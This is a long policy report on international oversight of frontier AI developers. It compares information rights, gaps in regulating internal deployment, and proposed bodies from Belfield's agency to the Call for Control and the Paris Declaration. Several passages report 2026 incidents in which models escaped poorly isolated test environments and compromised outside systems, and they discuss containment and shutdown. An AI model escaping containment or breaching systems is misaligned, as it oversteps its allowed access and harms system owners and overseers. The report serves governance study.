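# International oversight of frontier AI developers: who may demand information, and how

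## Why an overseer needs information that national regulators cannot reach

International oversight of frontier AI developers means that a body answering to several countries can find out what the builders of the most capable AI systems are doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, does this for nuclear technology. It inspects nuclear facilities in countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives other countries some assurance about what happens there. As of early December 2026, no international body can compel a frontier AI developer to disclose anything, except the European Union, which can do so only for models that companies place on its market.

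Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose AI models. According to the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters as of 2025, and China had 15%. The Panel wrote that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

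In this report, a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An information right is a legal power to obtain information by demanding documents, receiving notices, questioning staff, testing models or entering premises. If a company voluntarily lets a government institute test its model, the institute has access but no information right, because the company can stop whenever it likes. A central authority is an international or supranational body that holds information rights over developers in several countries, either directly or through their governments.

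### What a supervisor does

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills's post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes supervision as two powers that belong together. Officials can gather non-public information without a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, interviewing employees at every level and observing meetings. They can also choose how to respond to what they learn. If they find something worrying, they might give informal advice, require a change of practice, delay a launch or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. The approach developed in banking, where supervisors also examine new products before they reach customers.

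Without information, an official with discretion can only guess what to do. Discretion matters too, because an official without it has to wait for a rule that fits, and nobody yet knows which rules will fit frontier AI. Wills's case for supervision rests largely on that ignorance. Supervision lets a government watch first, build expertise and hold off on rigid rules until it has evidence of a serious risk.

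Wills lists several drawbacks of supervision. Discretion can turn arbitrary, and supervisors may grow deferential towards companies that pay far higher salaries. Firms may struggle to know what compliance requires, and an agency full of company secrets attracts hackers. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could achieve the goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions, but the argument is about public servants overseeing companies under national law. An international supervisor would have to meet the conditions separately.

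Information rights vary a great deal in strength. This rough ranking, weakest first, goes by how much of the selecting the company still does:

1. Notice. The company must register, or must tell the overseer that some event has happened, such as a serious incident.
2. Periodic reports. The company sends set content at set times, usually as a summary in its own words.
3. Documents on demand. The overseer chooses what to read, including the test results behind a summary.
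4. Questions to staff and a seat in meetings. Officials hear what nobody wrote down.
5. Testing. Officials run the model themselves and, at the deepest level, examine its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.
6. Entry and standing presence. Officials work on the premises and watch operations as they happen.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nuclear power as its example of the top of the scale of access, since US inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. AI law is mostly near the bottom. A higher level of access isn't always more useful, because an overseer can learn more from asking an engineer the right question than from spending a week testing the wrong version of a model.

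### One model, three countries

Suppose a company has its headquarters in country A and trains a model there. It tests the model on rented servers in country B, uses it inside the company for seven months, and then sells it in country C. A has a law like California's, which requires reports of serious incidents and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. B has no AI law. C has an AI law that applies once a company puts a model on sale.

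| Period | What the company does | What A's regulator can learn | What B's regulator can learn | What C's regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Finishes training in A | Nothing yet | Nothing | Nothing |
| February | Tests the model on servers in B | Nothing until the next quarterly summary | That a data centre has a large foreign customer, if officials think to ask | Nothing |
| March to September | Staff use the model, retrain it and connect it to other systems | The company's own summary of the risks, each quarter; notice of any serious incident | Nothing, since the job on the servers has ended | Nothing |
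| October | Puts the model on sale in C | The report that the company publishes at release | What the public can read | Documentation of the version on sale, and whatever else C's law lets officials demand |

A's regulator is in the best position, but it receives the company's description of the risks without the supporting evidence. C's regulator receives more detail, but eight months after the tests and about a version that may differ considerably from the one staff were using in July. If C's officials ask about the July version, the company can reply that it was never on C's market.

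None of the three regulators would see the raw results of the February tests alongside a record of every change made to the model since, or any version that the staff ran with its safeguards removed. Nor could any of them check whether the summaries sent to A agree with the documentation sent to C, because no regulator holds both. A's officials might not even be free to share what they received. According to Kwon and Casper, California's statute lets state officials pass developers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, a list that does not include foreign regulators.

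C has reasons to care well before October. In several incidents in 2026, models got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. The owner of a compromised system may live in a country where the company has never sold anything.

### The circular problem of internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. The regulators in the example have the least information about this use, although it may be where they need information most. Kwon and Casper write that models used internally often have fewer restrictions than the public versions. Staff may work with "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario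 Amodei, has described its model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". A company's private decisions about internal use therefore shape what it later sells to the public.

Outsiders can learn about a product on sale without its maker's cooperation, because customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. They don't have these sources of information about a model that its developer keeps in-house.

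National regulators face a circular legal problem with internal models. A regulator normally first establishes that the law covers an activity, then compels disclosure, judges whether the company has complied, and enforces the law. To establish that the law covers an internal model, it needs to know how much computation went into training, what the model can do and what the staff use it for. But it may demand those facts only after establishing that the law covers the model.

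The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025, would require every covered developer to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials can make that request only to a company they know the Act covers. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that does not comply, and it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore train a model with 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual count of training computation) and use it in-house for years, arguably breaking the law the whole time. Kwon and Casper conclude that officials would have no way to detect this unless an employee spoke up.

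Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do better. As Kwon and Casper read them in January 2026, both require large developers to send confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York adds a register of developers, so officials know whom to ask, but not what to ask about, because the register lists companies and not the models they run internally. Both laws also call for a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

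The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. If the company classes each change as minor, it has no duty to update, and by March the January assessment describes a system that no longer exists. European law has a similar weakness, because the EU's detailed model reports are due when a company places a model on the market.

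*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes one way around this problem, which is for statutes to cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. An outsider can see a company's size and spending far more easily than the abilities of a model it has not released, so a regulator could decide which companies the law covers without knowing what they have built. Wills would shift the burden differently, by legally prohibiting any developer that has not submitted to supervision from training above a compute threshold. This helps, although developers would measure their own compute.

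Defining frontier AI by capability would make the problem worse. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, defines it this way and sets no compute threshold. This is a sensible description, since compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. But if the definition triggered a legal duty, a regulator would need test results to show that the duty applied before it could demand them.

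### What exists now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, do most of the government testing that the public hears about. Both examine frontier models before release, but neither can compel a developer to take part. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, noted in a July 2026 opinion piece that both work through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, and that the laboratories cite the tests as evidence of responsible development. This gives companies an incentive to cooperate, which is strongest when they expect a good result.

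The institutes also meet in a network, launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations". After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

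The Network works on evaluation methods. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise in which Singapore, Japan and the UK led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In July 2026 the Network published a best-practice document on third-party evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026). Such work would help a central authority, because comparing results from two countries is of little use if the testers measured different things. But the Network cannot compel disclosure. One member, the European Commission, has compulsory powers under EU law, but these do not extend to the other nine members. Members also represent national interests. NIST (2026) said that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

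The UN body has the widest membership but no information rights. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Its task is to assess published science on AI outside the military domain. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the Panel is "not a regulatory body" and will not set rules or enforce standards. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states that also has no enforcement role.

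The Panel can describe the gap. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, and a first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Panel found that, apart from a few legal disclosure duties, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The companies largely design the evaluations themselves. They also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model, and no outsider verifies those thresholds. The finding carries weight because the Panel's members come from every region, including the United States and China, and because it describes governments themselves as short of information.

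### Does the world need another body?

Many people think an overseer doesn't need information beyond what national regulators can reach. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that well-designed domestic laws can shape what developers do abroad, often without a dispute over jurisdiction, because other countries and companies copy good rules. The United States has three quarters of the largest clusters' computing power, so a single federal statute with strong information rights would cover most of what matters. It would also be much quicker to write than a treaty.

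In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the AI Act sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), citing Reuters. She may well be right about models on sale in Europe, and Kwon and Casper think the Act probably also covers systems that a company uses internally in the EU. But neither point applies to a model that runs only at a headquarters in California, which could still reach European computers if it escaped its test environment.

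A flaw in one company's test environment may well exist at its rivals, which will not learn of it unless somebody is obliged to report it. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, reads the recent incidents as engineering failures. If he is right, the solution is better engineering, which the companies have every reason to supply, but a registry makes as much sense for engineering failures as for anything more sinister.

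The case against a new body is weakest where it relies on voluntary testing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper that proposes starting with contracts between laboratories and outside supervisors, concedes that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to a country the contract does not cover. The paper concludes that lasting oversight needs statute. Voluntary testing also depends on the goodwill of governments as well as companies, and the US government has already made a request that would keep models from AISI.

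The remaining alternative, relying on national statutes, provides the strongest objection to a central authority. A home state (the country whose law governs a developer's headquarters and main operations) could collect the information under its own law and pass the relevant parts to other states, without any new institution. But states do not yet share such information routinely. The World Internet Conference's researchers assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The exchange of risk information across borders was among the clearest gaps. Under Wills's condition that supervision should come only where nothing lighter works, a central authority is justified if home states will not close that gap among themselves.

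## The international bodies that have been proposed

The proposed bodies range from a treaty agency that could send inspectors into a data centre to a forum for talks between ministers. Supporters of very different designs compare their proposals to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which makes the proposals sound more alike than they are. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, made the same comparison when he launched an appeal for a new institution in September 2026, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But his appeal does not mention inspections, which are central to the IAEA's work.

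The proposed bodies differ in what they could demand, and from whom. A few could inspect or audit. Others would see a model shortly before its release, or receive reports after something had gone wrong. Several proposals, including the one backed by the most heads of government, leave these powers undefined.

### Agencies that could inspect

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possibilities before most of the current proposals existed. Some of the eleven co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They listed eight jobs that international bodies might do, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and grouped the jobs into four model institutions:

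- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or distribute advanced AI, so that poorer countries could use it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to models.

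Only the governance organisation would hold information rights, and only if it took on compliance monitoring, which Ho and colleagues define as conducting audits or evaluations and issuing certificates or licences. When they matched jobs to purposes, they gave compliance monitoring a "yes" for managing geopolitical risks but only a "maybe" for ensuring that companies develop AI safely. Rival states most need to check on each other, but Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult.

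Lack of information would hamper the other institutions too. Ho and colleagues thought that the AI Safety Project might struggle to get enough access to models for its research. The UN's scientific panel, which now does much of what they wanted the Commission to do, has to work from published science.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the governance organisation more specifically, as an International AI Agency that would harmonise countries' rules on frontier AI and monitor how well they work. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, a double mandate borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

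National governments would collect most of the information first. Each would require its own companies to give notice of frontier training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and share the results of safety tests. Belfield expects these duties to grow stricter as models become more capable. Companies that had only to give notice of a training run could later have to argue in writing that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually to get approval in advance. Data centre reports could be followed by inspections to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

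Belfield would build the international agency in five phases:

1. Run the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. Develop the international network of AI safety institutes.
3. Develop safeguards (agreed rules and checks) through the AI summits.
4. Begin monitoring compliance with the safeguards.
5. Trial audits and inspections of data centres.

Governments have started the first two phases through AISI, CAISI and their network, but nobody has begun the fourth. The early phases need only a willingness to cooperate, but the fourth requires a government to let outsiders check its work and perhaps publish what they find. There is no reason to expect a network of institutes to become an inspectorate just by getting better at testing.

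The national rules that an international body would build on have also weakened since Belfield wrote. In 2024 a US executive order required developers to notify the federal government of the largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws in California and New York replace only part of it.

Belfield proposes to persuade reluctant governments by making access to chips depend on participation. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar exports of the most advanced AI chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, an international body audits states' regulation rather than companies. Belfield thinks the threat would be credible because few firms make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods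 that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agency would also have only five to ten large companies to watch.

These proposals assume that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute in a few visible places. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if developers learned to spread training across many sites or found algorithms that needed far less compute. An agency that monitored data centres would then miss some of the models it was set up to watch.

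*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a March 2025 paper by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". Any developer training above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is conditional in that training could continue as long as the audits went well.

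This design has the advantage of using existing institutes that already know how to test models. But each institute belongs to a government. CAISI would presumably play a large part in auditing the American companies, and the US government also expects it to advocate for US interests. Other countries would want to see the evidence behind a clean report, or send their own auditors along. The existing network has no procedure for either, since its members meet to compare methods.

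The most intrusive proposal is a draft treaty published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Article III of the draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). All parties to the treaty would sit in its conference, with one vote each. A technical secretariat would do the daily work, and its first divisions would cover chip tracking and manufacture, chip use, research controls, and the consolidation of information.

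A 15-member Executive Council could vote by majority to order a challenge inspection, the arms control term for an inspection of a site where someone suspects a violation. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes might be enough to send inspectors into a data centre in the United States or China over that government's objection.

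The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters cite as a precedent, has an even stronger rule on paper: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No state has ever requested one. Governments may fear embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, or that the other state will request an inspection in return. A right to inspect can therefore go unused for decades, and ISIA's council would be similarly tempted not to use its own.

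ISIA's director-general would also have an unusual emergency power. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the compute threshold, the boundaries of restricted research, or the size of the computing clusters that the treaty covers. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The power matters for gathering information as much as for prohibiting activity, because the threshold determines whom the rules cover. Without this power, a developer could train just below an outdated threshold while the parties spent a year negotiating a lower one.

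The powers are this broad because the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence everywhere, which requires knowing about every large cluster of chips, including those of companies that have no plans to sell anything. A body that only supervised developers could manage with much narrower powers. No government has adopted the draft.

### Bodies that would see a model before release

Canada's proposal is much lighter. In September 2026 the prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body in an interview with Bloomberg, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He had in mind a body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

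The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries, including the United States and China, and from the European Union, along with international organisations such as the IMF and the World Bank. The FSB is not based on a treaty, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The members look for weaknesses in the financial system, agree on recommendations by consensus, and then try to put them into national rules. In 2015, for example, the FSB published a standard for how much loss-absorbing debt and capital the world's largest banks should hold, so that taxpayers would not have to rescue them. The standard bound a bank only once the bank's own regulator had adopted it.

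Most of the pressure on members comes from peer review, which they all agree to undergo. A small team from other members' authorities sends out a questionnaire, examines how a country has carried out a particular reform, drafts a report, discusses it with the other members and publishes it. A country that has done little has to explain why to the other members, but nobody can fine it.

This works in banking because national supervisors already hold strong information rights, so a government that receives the FSB's questionnaire can find out the answers. Very few governments could do the same for a frontier AI developer. If reviewers asked how a country's regulator had assessed the models that companies use internally, most regulators would have to answer that they had no way of knowing about them. A published review might shame some governments into passing a law granting these rights, which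 would be worthwhile. Until they did, the board would be circulating information that companies had chosen to give its members.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a more ambitious board after speaking to his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said it would evaluate models before release to check that they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to a Canadian Press report published by Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The FSB does no comparable testing of banks. The board would need access from the developer to test a model, and a board built like the FSB could get it only if the developer agreed or its home state ordered the developer to provide it. The proposal doesn't specify which of these the board would rely on.

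On 3 December 2026 Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that the board had become more urgent and that "we need to set something up very quickly". He was speaking days after an apparent cyberattack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. When reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, he did not directly answer and said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). When asked in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed instead to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

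Industry leaders have also proposed oversight bodies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body that would review models up to 30 days before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokers in the United States. US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA. Its staff can demand documents and testimony from member firms and their employees, and can bar people from the industry if they refuse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules.

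FINRA's information rights thus depend on compulsory membership. If developers could join and leave a standards body freely, its reviews would be close to the testing that AISI and CAISI already do. The 30-day window has another drawback. Because it is counted back from the release date, reviewers would never see a model that was only used internally. In the earlier example of a company that used a model internally from March and put it on sale in October, they would first see the model in September, after staff had spent six months retraining it and connecting it to other systems.

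Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a forum led by the United States, and there have been reports of a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Altman was more specific about powers in May 2023, when he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the post *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. A forum would have none of those powers unless governments added them. One practical merit of American leadership is that most frontier developers are based in the United States, which could compel them by statute.

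Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting the leading companies write the rules. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that AI companies could work together on safety, Gomez called the request a red flag. According to CityNews, he said a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standard and try to "pull up the ladder behind them", which he described as regulatory capture. He wanted an approach that involved many more parties and dealt with the technology as it exists today.

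Gomez has a commercial interest, because Cohere competes with the companies he was criticising, but his worry is sensible. A company with thousands of employees can absorb a month's delay and pay for a large compliance department, while a small rival may not be able to. If the largest companies also design the tests, they may favour ones that suit their own models.

The objection is weaker against information rights than against standards and approvals. A duty to report serious incidents costs a small company little and doesn't stop it from selling its product. Belfield makes a related point about compute thresholds, which exempt companies that train smaller models. The harder problem is who would restrain an international industry body. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, whose board has more public members than industry ones. An international version would need a similar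 public authority above it. None exists, and creating one would require much of the diplomacy that an industry body is supposed to avoid.

### Reports after something goes wrong

In their open letter of October, Hinton, Bengio and the other scientists asked for a body with a narrower job. It would set containment standards for models with advanced cyber capabilities and keep a registry of security incidents, which they said should eventually become public. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models air-gapped (cut off from external networks) at first, with independent oversight. Six American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House a month earlier, but the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. According to Report, they wanted organisations that develop or test such models to adopt strict containment standards at once, while governments worked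 on formal oversight.

A registry's right to information is probably the easiest to agree on, because a company reports an event that has already happened and need not disclose model weights or training methods. Often the victim also knows about the event, so the company takes a risk by not reporting it.

A registry holds only what somebody has noticed and classed as an incident, so it would reveal little about a dangerous capability that had not yet caused trouble. If reporting were voluntary, the most candid company would appear to have the worst record. A legal duty on every developer to report would remove most of that disadvantage. Delaying publication, as the scientists' word "eventually" allows, might make early reports franker, but outsiders would have to wait to learn from them.

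Checking compliance with the containment standards would require stronger powers than running the registry. An overseer can't tell from an incident report whether a company has disconnected a model from the internet. Someone would have to inspect the network before an incident as well as after.

A month later, nine governments and nine companies moved towards shared incident reports by signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November and published by Government.nl. The signatories included France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. The United States, China, Google DeepMind and Meta did not sign.

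The signatories committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems. They saw value in aligning how they classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones among companies, among governments or between the two. They also included "material precursor signals of serious harm", which goes further than a registry of past incidents. As for an institution, they agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope could be.

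The developers' own promises go further on disclosure than the section on incidents does. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to be able to shut a model down during training and internal use, a period that most disclosure law covers poorly. The declaration does not specify who should receive these disclosures or how detailed they should be. Support for independent evaluation applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and is to be consistent with existing practices, so a company could reasonably conclude that it was already complying.

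Part of the declaration could produce new information fairly soon. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing protocols and stress-test results. This would help outsiders compare models from different companies, but it would not help much with the most important findings, since the companies would presumably have a say in what counts as sensitive. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may currently be the best source on internal deployment.

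### Proposals that leave the powers open

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal with the broadest political support on 21 September 2026. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and "sufficient access" for qualified independent evaluators. It also calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

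News reports differ on how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission, and *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (InfoCom, 2026) reported 22 countries. The text remains open to further endorsements. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch.

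The Call does not specify any right to information for the new institution. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing a manual for countries that want to do their own checks. The signatories don't identify who would decide whether an evaluator's access was sufficient, or what would happen if a company refused access. They also did not define the capability thresholds, establish an agency or create a mandatory global testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Capability thresholds also bring back the circular problem of internal deployment, because the institution would need test results to know when to convene anyone.

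Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Stubb told Politico that he would like a new institution under the UN, similar to the IAEA, but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that have reservations about the UN. According to InfoCom, Støre suggested the G7 and G20 as more focused forums for advancing the discussion. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. These choices probably made the text easier to sign, and they left the disagreement over powers to a later negotiation.

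Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks negotiation is a distraction. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, while the companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the US government could already hold developers to account by enforcing European law and the laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

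He is right about the timing, and prosecutors can demand evidence under powers that no proposed body is likely to get soon. But a criminal investigation normally begins after a break-in. A government would not learn from it what a foreign company was planning to train, or what the company's last round of safety tests had found. A government can both enforce existing law and negotiate new information rights, since the two serve different purposes.

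China has backed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025 and 29 states founded in Shanghai a year later. China presented it as a way to spread the benefits of AI, particularly to developing countries, and to coordinate rules and standards. The organisation cannot compel developers to disclose anything, and so far it has given outsiders no more insight into Chinese laboratories than they had before. It could still help outsiders get information later, because China is home to most of the frontier developers outside the United States, and Chinese officials might find it easier to share incident reports through an organisation they helped to create than through one designed in Washington or Brussels.

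### The proposals compared

Where a proposal copies an existing body without giving details, the table shows what the copy would imply.

| Proposal | Members | Information rights | Whom it binds | What it may do with the information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization, from Ho and colleagues | States, perhaps with companies and civil society | Audits and evaluations, if it monitors compliance at all | Left open | Issue certificates or licences | Academic model, 2023 |
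| International AI Agency, from Belfield | States | Monitoring of national regimes; later, data centre audits and inspections | States, and companies through national law | Certify national regimes, on which chip imports would depend | Academic proposal, 2024 |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | States, through their safety institutes | Audits of models, security and governance above a compute threshold | Developers above the threshold | Pause development | Academic proposal, 2025 |
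| International Superintelligence Agency | Treaty parties | Challenge inspections; monitoring of chips and their use | Treaty parties | Judge compliance; change thresholds | Draft treaty that no government has adopted |
| Technology stability board | Not settled; Canada has approached G7 and G20 ministers | Unspecified, though Solomon spoke of evaluation before release | Nobody, if it copies the FSB | Make recommendations, if it copies the FSB | Under discussion on 3 December 2026 |
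| Hassabis's standards body | Developers, if it copies FINRA | Review up to 30 days before release | Its members | Discipline members, if it copies FINRA | Proposal |
| Scientists' incident registry | For governments to decide | Reports of significant security incidents | Organisations that develop or test cyber-capable models | Keep a registry and eventually publish it | Open letter, October 2026 |
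| Institution in the Call for Control | UN member states | Unspecified | Unspecified | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | 22 signatories agreed to "explore" it |
| Mechanism in the Paris Declaration | Unspecified; nine governments and nine companies signed | Unspecified | Nobody yet | Unspecified | Signatories will explore whether it would help |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | No power to compel disclosure | No developer | Support cooperation among members | Founded July 2026 |

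The proposals with the most specific information rights come from researchers and campaigners, and no government has adopted them. The proposals governments have signed leave those rights for later, partly because heads of government had only weeks to react to the summer's incidents, whereas academics had been working on their designs for years. Information rights are also the part of an agreement that burdens a government, because they require it to expose its own companies to foreign scrutiny. A government's support for an international institution is therefore weak evidence that it would support one that could demand a developer's test results.

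Many of the designs would also bind states first and reach companies through them, so an international agency couldn't obtain information that a government had no right to collect. Under Belfield's scheme, for example, a state could honestly report that its companies were obeying the law while knowing very little about their internal models, because its law had never required them to disclose more.

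## How an authority gains legal rights over foreign companies

A national regulator can usually compel only the companies within its territory. An international body has no territory, so it needs another source of legal authority over a developer. It has four options, all of which can be cancelled.

| Basis | What binds the company | Who can end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The home state's law carrying out the treaty | The home state | After a notice period, usually of months, or sooner if it repeals its own law |
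| Market access | The law of the country where the company sells | The company, by leaving; the country, by changing its law | Days for the company; months or years for the country |
| Supply of chips or cloud services | Conditions that the supplier's government imposes | That government, or a company that finds another supplier | Weeks or months for a rule; a cloud service can stop at once, but delivered chips keep working |
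| Contract or voluntary agreement | The company's own promise | Either side | At once, or after the agreed notice |

A treaty gives an authority a strong right over a foreign company if the company's home state writes that right into law. The Chemical Weapons Convention itself binds only states, but American chemical plants have to admit international inspectors because Congress passed an act in 1998 to implement it. The same act lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the convention doesn't contain. A state can also leave the convention on 90 days' notice.

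A country can impose rules on a foreign company without the home state's agreement by making them a condition of selling in its market. A company that sells there accepts the rules. Because the company can stay away instead, the strength of this condition depends on how valuable the market is. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

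Conditions on the supply of chips and cloud computing can reach companies that sell nothing abroad. Belfield's plan, for example, would make chip exports depend on certification. But the governments that control the supply can change policy quickly. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that attached security and reporting conditions to some large exports of AI chips. A new administration scrapped it in May, days before companies had to comply. Supply conditions also work poorly on American developers, because the US government controls much of the supply.

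Contracts, such as the testing agreements that AISI and CAISI have with developers, take the least time to set up, but either side can withdraw. Legislators can still give a voluntary promise some legal effect. For example, the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

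### Who falls under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gains legal rights over foreign companies through their access to the EU market. Its AI Office is the closest thing to a central authority over frontier developers, because it acts for 27 countries and nearly all the frontier developers it supervises are based outside the EU. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act. But the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose AI models and delegates the work to the AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains.

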